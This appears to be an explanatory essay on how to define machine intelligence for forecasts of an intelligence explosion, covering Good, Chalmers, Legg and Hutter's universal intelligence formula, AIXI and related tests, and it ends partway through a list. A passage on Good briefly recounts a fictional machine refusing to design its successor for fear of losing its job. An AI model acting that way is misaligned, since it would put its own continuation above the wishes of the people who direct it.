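# Defining machine intelligence as broad problem-solving, without consciousness, for forecasting an intelligence explosion

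## What does a forecast of an intelligence explosion claim, and why does it need a definition of intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability far past the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in the 1960s. Its prominent later defenders, according to the philosopher Thorstad, include the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. For decades the idea was mostly speculation. Now AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are racing to automate AI research (Booth 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*), and forecasters expect the outcome soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

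Every version of the forecast predicts that something will grow, and most authors call it intelligence. Until they define intelligence, nobody can tell what would make the forecast true.

### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Whoever managed that could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and then reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

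Three years later, Good replaced the lizard with a definition. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines a machine as ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded directly from this that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

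Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the step that Good had skipped. Suppose people designed the first such machine. If it can design a better machine than any that people can design, it can design a better machine than itself. The same is true of each successor, so if each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the series as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on.

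This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including for loops in which people still do nearly all the work and loops whose gains soon taper off. An intelligence explosion is the case in which the gains continue and add up to a large increase in capability.

The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine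 would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Both of his dates have passed, which counts against his timing, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Machine design is one of those activities, so the machine is better at it by definition, and Good doesn't have to show that general intelligence brings engineering skill. His argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that surpasses people at most intellectual activities but is a poor AI researcher.

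### Chalmers's levels and premises

Chalmers split the forecast into levels. "AI", in his special use of the word, is artificial intelligence of at least human level, meaning at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Three premises then lead to the conclusion that there will be AI++:

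- The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
- The extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- The amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers supported the equivalence premise by arguing that people could emulate a brain, or do by design what evolution did without foresight. For the extension premise, he argued that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. The amplification premise rests on Good's loop. Chalmers was deliberately cautious about timing, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. Patel's date for AI at least that capable is now four years away.

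Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops capable systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build better ones, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of will. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent the explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

Separating the argument into steps lets a sceptic say which one is wrong. The steps also need different measures of intelligence. Saying that AI+ has arrived requires only a ranking that includes the most intelligent human. AI++ also requires a measure of how far apart the ranked systems are, because "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" compares two distances.

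### What goes wrong without a definition

Chalmers presented the argument in a talk at the City University of New York in 2009. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who was in the audience, complained afterwards that Chalmers had not defined AI++, AI+ or even AI. He argued that nobody could tell one level from the next without some way to measure intelligence. He also objected that the talk started from the growth of computing power and ended with conclusions about intelligence, which he did not think were the same thing.

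The published article answers part of this complaint. Chalmers sets the levels of intelligence by comparison with people, and he stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence. But he still ranks systems without saying what he ranks them by. For simplicity, he assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. He grants that a critic might reject this assumption, and he offers a formal version of the argument that does without it. Pigliucci's central complaint therefore still applies to the simple version, because a reader can accept all three premises and still not know what to look for.

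Pigliucci worried about inferring growth in intelligence from growth in chip speeds, and it is just as easy today to make that inference from test scores. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. Salvaggio, who reports these figures, objects that such benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check, and that developers train models on the same kind of problem. Progress on these problems need not bring progress in whatever else a system needs to improve itself. Even someone who thinks Salvaggio too pessimistic needs an account of what else self-improvement requires.

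### What a usable definition must do

A definition that serves this forecast has to apply to very different systems. Chalmers's levels put average people, geniuses, mice and machines that nobody has built yet on one scale. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a general definition of intelligence for machines, points out that a machine's body, senses and means of communication may be nothing like ours. Psychologists can write separate tests for children and adults, but that approach fails when the subjects differ this much. Familiar signs of intelligence also mislead. People once took feats of memory and arithmetic as signs of a good mind, but these are trivial for a computer.

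The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered, in a reply to commentators also titled *The Singularity*, that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. That is a fair defence of the forecast's importance, but a weaker defence of using the measure to compare intelligence, since a measure can capture what people value and still rank an unfamiliar machine wrongly.

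The scale must also continue above the human level, and the intelligence quotient (IQ), the most familiar measure, fails there. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers instead fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Either way, as Legg and Hutter note, the score compares a person with a group of other people. They conclude that machines need an absolute measure, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the group of machines being compared.

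The definition must be operational, meaning that observers can use it to tell from outside whether a property is present and to what degree. Good recounts that Turing, for the purposes of his 1950 paper, defined "thinking" as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. The psychologist Edwin Boring went further and said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter find this less facetious than it sounds, but it doesn't help with a system for which no one has a suitable test. Chalmers also interpreted intelligence operationally, measuring it for the purposes of his argument wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs.

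An operational definition of this kind leaves out phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel a burn. Good separated what machines can do from what they feel from the start. Against the objection that machines cannot be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that perhaps machines could feel after all. In the 1965 paper, he includes machine pain among the ethical problems, but his argument for the explosion concerns only what machines can do.

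Finally, the definition has to include the ability to design AI, because that ability drives the loop. This requirement excludes narrow AI, such as a chess program, which performs well on one kind of task and fails outside it. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) recounts how programmers reduced chess, which people once argued would take general intelligence to win, to searching a tree of moves and countermoves. A program built that way can beat a champion without contributing anything to the design of its successor. General AI can handle many kinds of problems. Roitblat traces the idea to a 1958 speech in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds.

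Good saw that even within chess, a win might reveal very little about a machine's ability, because a machine could occasionally beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap. He called this a hollow victory and proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be useless and only the general principles of chess would help.

AI research is much less uniform than chess. It includes writing code, choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing that an approach has failed. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not change course when an approach was clearly failing. Models have improved quickly since then, so the result is a poor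 guide to what they can do now, but it shows how a definition based on coding skill could miss part of the ability that AI research requires.

### The working definition

The usual candidate definition of intelligence is the ability to solve problems and achieve goals across a wide range of environments that are not fully known in advance. An environment here is whatever a system acts on and receives observations from, including the rule that decides what counts as success. A chessboard with an opponent and the rules of the game is an environment, and so is a laboratory with a research question.

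The wording adapts Legg and Hutter's statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They arrived at it by comparing ten definitions, mostly by psychologists. These definitions describe an individual interacting with its surroundings and succeeding at something. They also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual can't fully predict its surroundings. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, so their definition doesn't list them. They allow that a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack.

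This definition does not refer to a species, a kind of hardware or inner experience, and its scale does not stop at the human average, so it suits a forecast about machines unlike us. But it does not mention designing AI. It covers the loop only if AI research is among the environments, and even then a system could do well overall while being mediocre at AI research. The definition also leaves open how wide the range of environments must be, how to weigh one against another, and whether a solution that needed a warehouse of computers counts as much as one that needed little computing. Anyone who rests the forecast on this definition has to settle these points and show that general problem-solving does not require consciousness and can grow far beyond the human level.

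## What does it mean to solve problems across varied and unpredictable environments?

The working definition has four parts: a system, a goal, a range of environments, and the system's initial ignorance of which environment it faces.

The system can be anything that receives observations and responds with actions, such as a rat, a person or a computer program. Giving it a goal is harder, because many systems could not follow an explanation of what they are supposed to do. Animal trainers solve this problem with treats, and Legg and Hutter use a similar method. In their framework, every environment sends the system a number called the reward, which indicates how good its current situation is, and the system's task is to collect as much reward as possible. That task never changes, but the system has to find out what earns reward in each environment, which might be winning a game or solving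 a puzzle. Because the rule for success is part of the environment, ordinary chess and a version in which the first player to lose every piece wins are different environments, even though the board and pieces are the same.

A system that has to cope with surprises will often do worse at a task than a system specialized for it. Legg and Hutter (2006) accept in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an intelligent system may not be the best possible in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn.

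### Where the definition comes from

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The parts of Legg and Hutter's own definition also appear in the psychologists' definitions. W. V. Bingham wrote of the ability "to solve new problems", and W. F. Dearborn of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", which is useful only to someone with incomplete knowledge. Robert Sternberg let goals vary from person to person, so one may want good grades and another to be a very good basketball player. Dean Simonton referred to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

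Legg and Hutter built their case on ten definitions that they chose because they thought the definitions took a similar perspective, so the agreement among the ten is only weak evidence that psychologists agree. They passed over Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it leaves abstract thinking undefined. They also passed over V. A. C. Henmon's definition because it counted the knowledge someone possesses, and by that standard a library might be intelligent.

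Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity" makes it hard to compare a young child, who learns fast but knows little, with an adult. Legg and Hutter answer that the comparison depends on how much time the test allows. Solving a hard problem at once may show only experience, and solving it eventually may require only trying a vast number of answers. They therefore treat intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a machine that had only memorised today's AI research might help to build its first successor, but later successors would depend on research that nobody has done yet.

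### How AI researchers define it

AI researchers also tend to define intelligence by success, but they disagree about which successes count. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) defines it as whatever produces successful behaviour. In a fuller statement, Albus describes a system that acts appropriately "in an uncertain environment", where an appropriate action is one that makes success more likely. Legg and Hutter consider this especially close to their own view.

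Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". Ben Goertzel defined it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Neither definition requires success across varied environments, so a champion chess program might qualify. Complexity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the system does, so a system could succeed there by doing nothing.

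John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as physical strength and money. In *What is artificial intelligence?* (2004), McCarthy denied that intelligence is a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. He thought it involved many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. Asked whether there was a solid definition that did not refer to human intelligence, he replied "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by judging a system on what it achieves, whatever procedures it uses.

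*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang wants a definition to stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to the way people talk about animals and human experts. But Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* already describes intelligence as an ability to achieve goals. "Insufficient knowledge" also matches the ignorance in Legg and Hutter's definition. Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about "insufficient resources", such as too little time or computing power, which they think a definition should not include.

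### Two kinds of unpredictability

An environment can be unpredictable because its outcomes are random, like the rolls of a fair die, or because its rules are unknown, like those of a game nobody has explained. The odds of a fair die are already known, so learning helps only with the unknown rules.

Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game can illustrate both. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, the chance of exactly one head is 1/2, and the chances of zero and two heads are 1/4 each. Guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, while either of the other guesses earns 25 cents, so the best strategy is to guess one head every time. Once the player knows this, more learning can't improve their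 strategy, even though they still can't predict any single toss.

Now suppose the coins may be biased and the player doesn't know how. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the chances are:

- zero heads: (1 − p)²
- one head: 2p(1 − p)
- two heads: p²

Guessing two heads is best when p² is greater than 2p(1 − p), which happens when p is above 2/3. Similarly, guessing zero is best when p is below 1/3. If p is 0.9, guessing two wins 81% of the time and guessing one wins only 18%. The player sees how the coins land in every round and can count the heads. Ten rounds with these coins would produce about 18 heads in 20 tosses. Fair coins would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the player has good reason to switch to guessing two.

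The table compares the average winnings of three players over 100 rounds. One always guesses one head and another always guesses two. The third, the learner, guesses one head for ten rounds and then switches to the best guess for those coins, assuming ten rounds are enough to recognise the bias.

| Chance of heads for each coin | Always guesses one | Always guesses two | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
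| 0.5 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.9 | $18.00 | $81.00 | $74.70 |
| 0.1 | $18.00 | $1.00 | $74.70 |

Always guessing two beats the learner when the coins favour heads, but only because that guess happens to suit those coins. Across the three games, the learner averages about $66, compared with $36 for always guessing two and $29 for always guessing one.

Someone tossing a coin of unknown bias still knows the game and lacks only one number. AI researchers can know much less. Once they have measured the random variation between repeated runs of the same training program, it resembles the toss of a fair coin, but whether an untried design will work at all may depend on rules that nobody has yet discovered.

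### Why luck does not count

Legg and Hutter use another game to address the concern that a definition based only on results might reward luck. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no, then moves on to the next note. A sensible player might try both answers a few times, but would be saying yes every time by the thirteenth round. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

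Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. They judge a system by whether it takes the actions most likely to succeed based on its evidence, even if one ends badly.

An observer can apply this standard without examining the player's reasons, by averaging the player's results over many games. In most games where answering yes has been rewarded for twelve rounds, it will presumably be rewarded in the thirteenth, so players who follow the pattern will do better overall. But in a collection of games full of murderous questioners, a suspicious player would do better, so Legg and Hutter need an assumption about which environments count most. Their formula gives more weight to simpler ones.

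### What breadth adds

Shuffling the chess pieces, as Good proposed, would have defeated a machine that relied on memorised openings. Legg and Hutter consider changing the rules as well. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, would still be formidable under new rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it. Deep Blue ranks first if that match is the only test, but Kasparov would win easily across many variants of chess.

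Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on the intelligence explosion, similarly point out that Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be helpless in a pond. The example may seem unfair, since Watson has no limbs. Richard Ngo, whose *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) uses a version of Legg and Hutter's definition, clarified in a discussion of that report that their framework treats a system's body as part of its environment. The system itself only sends the body instructions, so neither having a stronger body nor lacking one changes how intelligent it is. A fair test would connect Watson to a swimming robot. Watson would still fail, because its designers built it to answer quiz questions and gave it no way to learn to swim.

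### Intelligence as prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea by dividing the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares an intelligent system to an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have very little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, whatever its parts.

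In the coin game, a player predicts by estimating the chances of zero, one and two heads, and steers by choosing a guess. Suppose the coins are fair and a correct guess of two heads now pays $5. The prediction stays the same, but the best guess changes to two, which earns an average of $1.25 a round, compared with 50 cents for guessing one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that observers can score predictions objectively if they choose the right scoring rule. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. An honest forecaster who says 80% averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 points. One who claims to be certain the event will happen averages 0.8, so this rule rewards false confidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, honest forecasts earn the best average score, and false certainty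 risks an infinite penalty.

Good predictors with the same information tend to converge on the same predictions, because there is only one reality to predict. Good steerers can aim for different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals do on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that making a system more capable improves its predictions but does not automatically make it pursue the outcomes people want. Legg and Hutter's definition is compatible with this, because their environments supply the goal. A high score shows that a system can pursue the goals it is given, but doesn't show what it would pursue without them.

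A system can predict or steer well without doing so broadly. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any human player. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both as working in narrow domains. A forecast of an intelligence explosion that defines intelligence in their terms must therefore also specify that the prediction and steering work across a wide range of environments.

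*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine *Reason*, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. If intelligence includes steering by definition, then every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares have built their conclusion into their premise. Their supplement partly answers this by arguing that good prediction often requires steering, because scientists must plan experiments and change course when their equipment proves inadequate. That is a good reason to expect strong predictors to plan, but it doesn't establish that they will have lasting goals of their own in the outside world.

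The objection weakens the forecast of an intelligence explosion less than it weakens the book's argument about danger. Designing a better AI system is a kind of steering, because it means finding one of the few designs that work among a great many that don't. A machine that could only predict would still need people, or other machines, to act on its predictions.

### Are bacteria intelligent?

Bacteria, viruses and cockroaches multiply in many places where people would struggle to survive. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, they might seem to have more of it than we do. Legg and Hutter noted, while discussing tests for animals, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. This problem is greater for Albus, who assumes that intelligence results from natural selection, which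 favours whatever reproduces well.

One fix is to require a wide range of goals as well as environments. Legg and Hutter's framework already does this, because each environment includes its own rule for success. Biologists who measure success by counting offspring, by contrast, apply the same rule in habitats as different as a hot spring and a human gut. A broad test would also include environments that reward escaping a maze, winning at chess or proving a theorem. Bacteria would fail nearly all of these, and cockroaches most of them.

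Besides, individual bacteria don't do most of the adapting. When a population becomes resistant to a drug, it's usually because the resistant bacteria survived and multiplied, which doesn't require any bacterium to work out what to do. But the psychologists' definitions mostly describe an individual that learns. If we treat the whole population as the system, it deserves some credit for solving a problem it had never met. But it solves such problems slowly, enormous numbers of bacteria die in the process, and it can do so only when the solution helps its members reproduce.

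### Ability or inclination?

A low test score can mean that someone couldn't solve the problems or that they didn't care to. Ngo had paraphrased Legg and Hutter's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In a 2021 discussion of Ngo's report, a commenter called Linch thought that this changed the meaning, and gave the example of a child doing Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that involves completing patterns of shapes, with no particular interest in it. For such a child, doing well on the test is different from achieving a goal.

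Ngo replied that Legg and Hutter's environments include the goal, in the form of a reward, so it is accurate to call each environment a task. This settles the wording, but a reward works only on a system that responds to it. The psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to separate intelligence from motivation, and wrote that testers try to rule out the effects of "the child's zeal, interest, industry". Legg and Hutter don't try to separate them, because they argue that intelligence a system has no desire to use is unobservable and has no practical consequence. Goertzel's *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) likewise points out that nobody can measure intelligence that is never used.

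Their definition therefore measures what a system achieves when someone offers it a reward, which depends on both its ability and its inclination. Testers can partly separate the two by changing the reward. If a bored child's score jumps when each correct answer earns a prize, the earlier score reflected a lack of interest. Even the higher score shows only that the child can do at least that well.

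Linch also worried that if intelligence means success across environments, then more intelligence is always better for the system that has it, purely by definition. Linch would have preferred to leave that open, and gave the example of agents that win more trust from others by proving that they are less clever. Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful for thinking about advanced AI. But he was willing to accept an odd consequence of the behavioural definition, which is that extra memory would make a system less intelligent if it somehow made the system less successful across all environments. A definition based on processes is attractive for forecasting because it might help to predict how a machine will perform in environments where nobody has tested it.

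Forecasters also need to distinguish ability from inclination. Chalmers counted a lack of will among his defeaters. If a definition counts an unwilling machine as unintelligent, forecasters can't assess that defeater separately from intelligence. They can avoid this by taking "ability" to mean what a machine would achieve if it pursued the goal. They then have to ask whether it will pursue the goal, or whether people can get it to.

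## Can the definition be written as a formula?

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all environments μ in E

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the intelligence score. π is the system, or agent, and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) measures the agent's success in that environment, and K(μ) measures the environment's complexity. Σ means "add up", and E is the set of environments to include. The formula multiplies the agent's success in each environment by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex, then adds up the results.

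### What each part means

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The observations might be "cold", "warm" and "hot", with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3, and the actions might be left, right, up and down. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each new observation and reward.

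V is the total reward the agent can expect, and adding up rewards requires deciding how much later ones count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and is ahead from then on. AI researchers often settle such comparisons by discounting, or counting later rewards for less. If each cycle of delay takes 5% off a reward, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want such a limit in a definition of intelligence because, whatever the limit, some tasks require planning further ahead. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

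Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as the set E of every environment that a computer could simulate. E includes games of chance, because a program can state the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. It excludes incomputable environments, which nobody could run as tests and most of which would have little structure to learn. No known law of physics is incomputable, as they point out, so a laboratory with a research question to answer presumably belongs in E.

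K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce them. For an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Using the formula also requires choosing a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program.

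E contains infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of writing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to choose the simpler rule. Similarly, agents that expect simple rules will score higher under the definition because they will do better in the environments with the most weight.

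### Why a simple learner outscores a chess specialist

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a complexity of 5 bits and chess with a complexity of 40 bits. A chess specialist plays perfect chess but scores zero in the simple game. A simple learner does fairly well in the simple game and almost always loses at chess.

| | Simple game (K = 5) | Chess (K = 40) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
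| Weight | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | |
| V of the chess specialist | 0 | 1 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| V of the simple learner | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01875 |

The learner's score is about 20 billion times the specialist's. Nearly all of the learner's score comes from the simple game (0.6 × 0.03125), and losing every game of chess would lower it by less than one part in a trillion.

This fits the intuition that a chess computer lacks general intelligence, but it makes it even easier for a system to score well overall while being poor at AI research. AI research is surely much more complex than 40 bits, so it has almost no weight on any simple reference machine. To connect the formula to an intelligence explosion, a forecaster has to add the empirical claim that agents able to master a great many simple environments also tend to be good at AI research.

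### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula by comparing agents of increasing sophistication. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It gets some reward, because some environments give it whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Only agents that try to do badly would score lower. A specialist such as Deep Blue also scores very low, for the reason in the example above.

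A simple agent that keeps a table does better than either. For each observation, it records the average reward that has followed each action. 90% of the time, it chooses the action with the highest average, and the other 10% it acts at random. Almost every environment has some pattern that this method can exploit.

In an environment with two actions, up and down, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate. The table-keeper can't learn that the reward comes from switching, because it keeps only one average for "up" and one for "down". An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can discover that "up" is rewarded after "down" and "down" is rewarded after "up".

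Both agents look only one reward ahead, so they do poorly in an environment that works like a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top it always slides back down, which gives 16 times the reward that resting would have given in the same cycle. Resting for the first two cycles gives a total reward of 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 0.25. The two-step agent mostly rests, because resting has the better immediate reward. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

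Legg and Hutter argue that each of these agents generally outscores the one before because it can adapt to every pattern the previous one can, and more. This is plausible, but they don't prove it for every environment. A bigger table also takes longer to fill, so the agent learns more slowly and may miss early rewards.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score because it maximises the quantity that the formula measures. At each step, it considers every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since it relies on K, which no computer can calculate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the far end of a continuum that also includes human-level AI and superintelligence,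 and argues that this makes exact thresholds for the other two unnecessary.

Legg and Hutter could not say where people belong on this scale. They expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments. But because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses, they wondered whether some learning programs might score almost as high. This complicates Chalmers's levels, which start from the average human.

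### Why nobody can calculate the score

No general method can compute an environment's complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. One could try programs in order of length, but some run forever, and no general method can identify all of these in advance (the halting problem). A shorter program that is still running might yet finish and reproduce the environment, so the searcher can't be sure of having found the shortest. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, count this as a major limitation of the formula. Even if K were known, a tester would face infinitely many environments, each of which could go on forever.

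Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if researchers defined intelligence by a fixed list of tests, developers could build a system that did nothing but pass those tests.

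### Turning the formula into a test

In the C-test, an early relative of universal intelligence from the late 1990s, subjects continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. Its designers calculated each sequence's complexity with a computable substitute for K, and people's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But fairly simple programs later did reasonably well on IQ questions of this kind, and the C-test never requires a subject to act on anything. Researchers are still developing the test, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes an "LLM-referenced" version.

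Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test in which the subject does have to act. They avoided calculating K by generating random programs symbol by symbol and using each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so a plain average of the agent's results gives simple environments more weight. The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random events. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

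Most agents ran on 10,000 sampled programs, but the slowest, a practical approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI, ran on fewer. When the agents had 100,000 cycles to learn each environment, they finished in the expected order. An agent that acted at random came last, followed by one that tracks average rewards but ignores observations. Next came three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, and MC-AIXI came first. With less time, every agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first because its complex model of the world was slow to learn. This supports the worry that a more powerful agent may not win when rewards come early. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

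The results show that a rough approximation of the formula preserves its ranking, at least for simple learning programs. Legg and Veness acknowledge that this doesn't show the test measures intelligence, since they judged the test partly by whether it produced the order they expected.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) is more critical of the formula. It estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. However, the size of the problem depends on the reference machine, because complex environments are individually unlikely but very numerous. In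 the BF sample, fewer than 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness looked through some of the programs, and many with about 30 symbols already seemed incomprehensible.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed several repairs:

- They replaced K with a computable measure that adds a penalty for slow responses to the length of the program.
- They excluded environments in which an agent can reach a point where nothing it does affects its reward.
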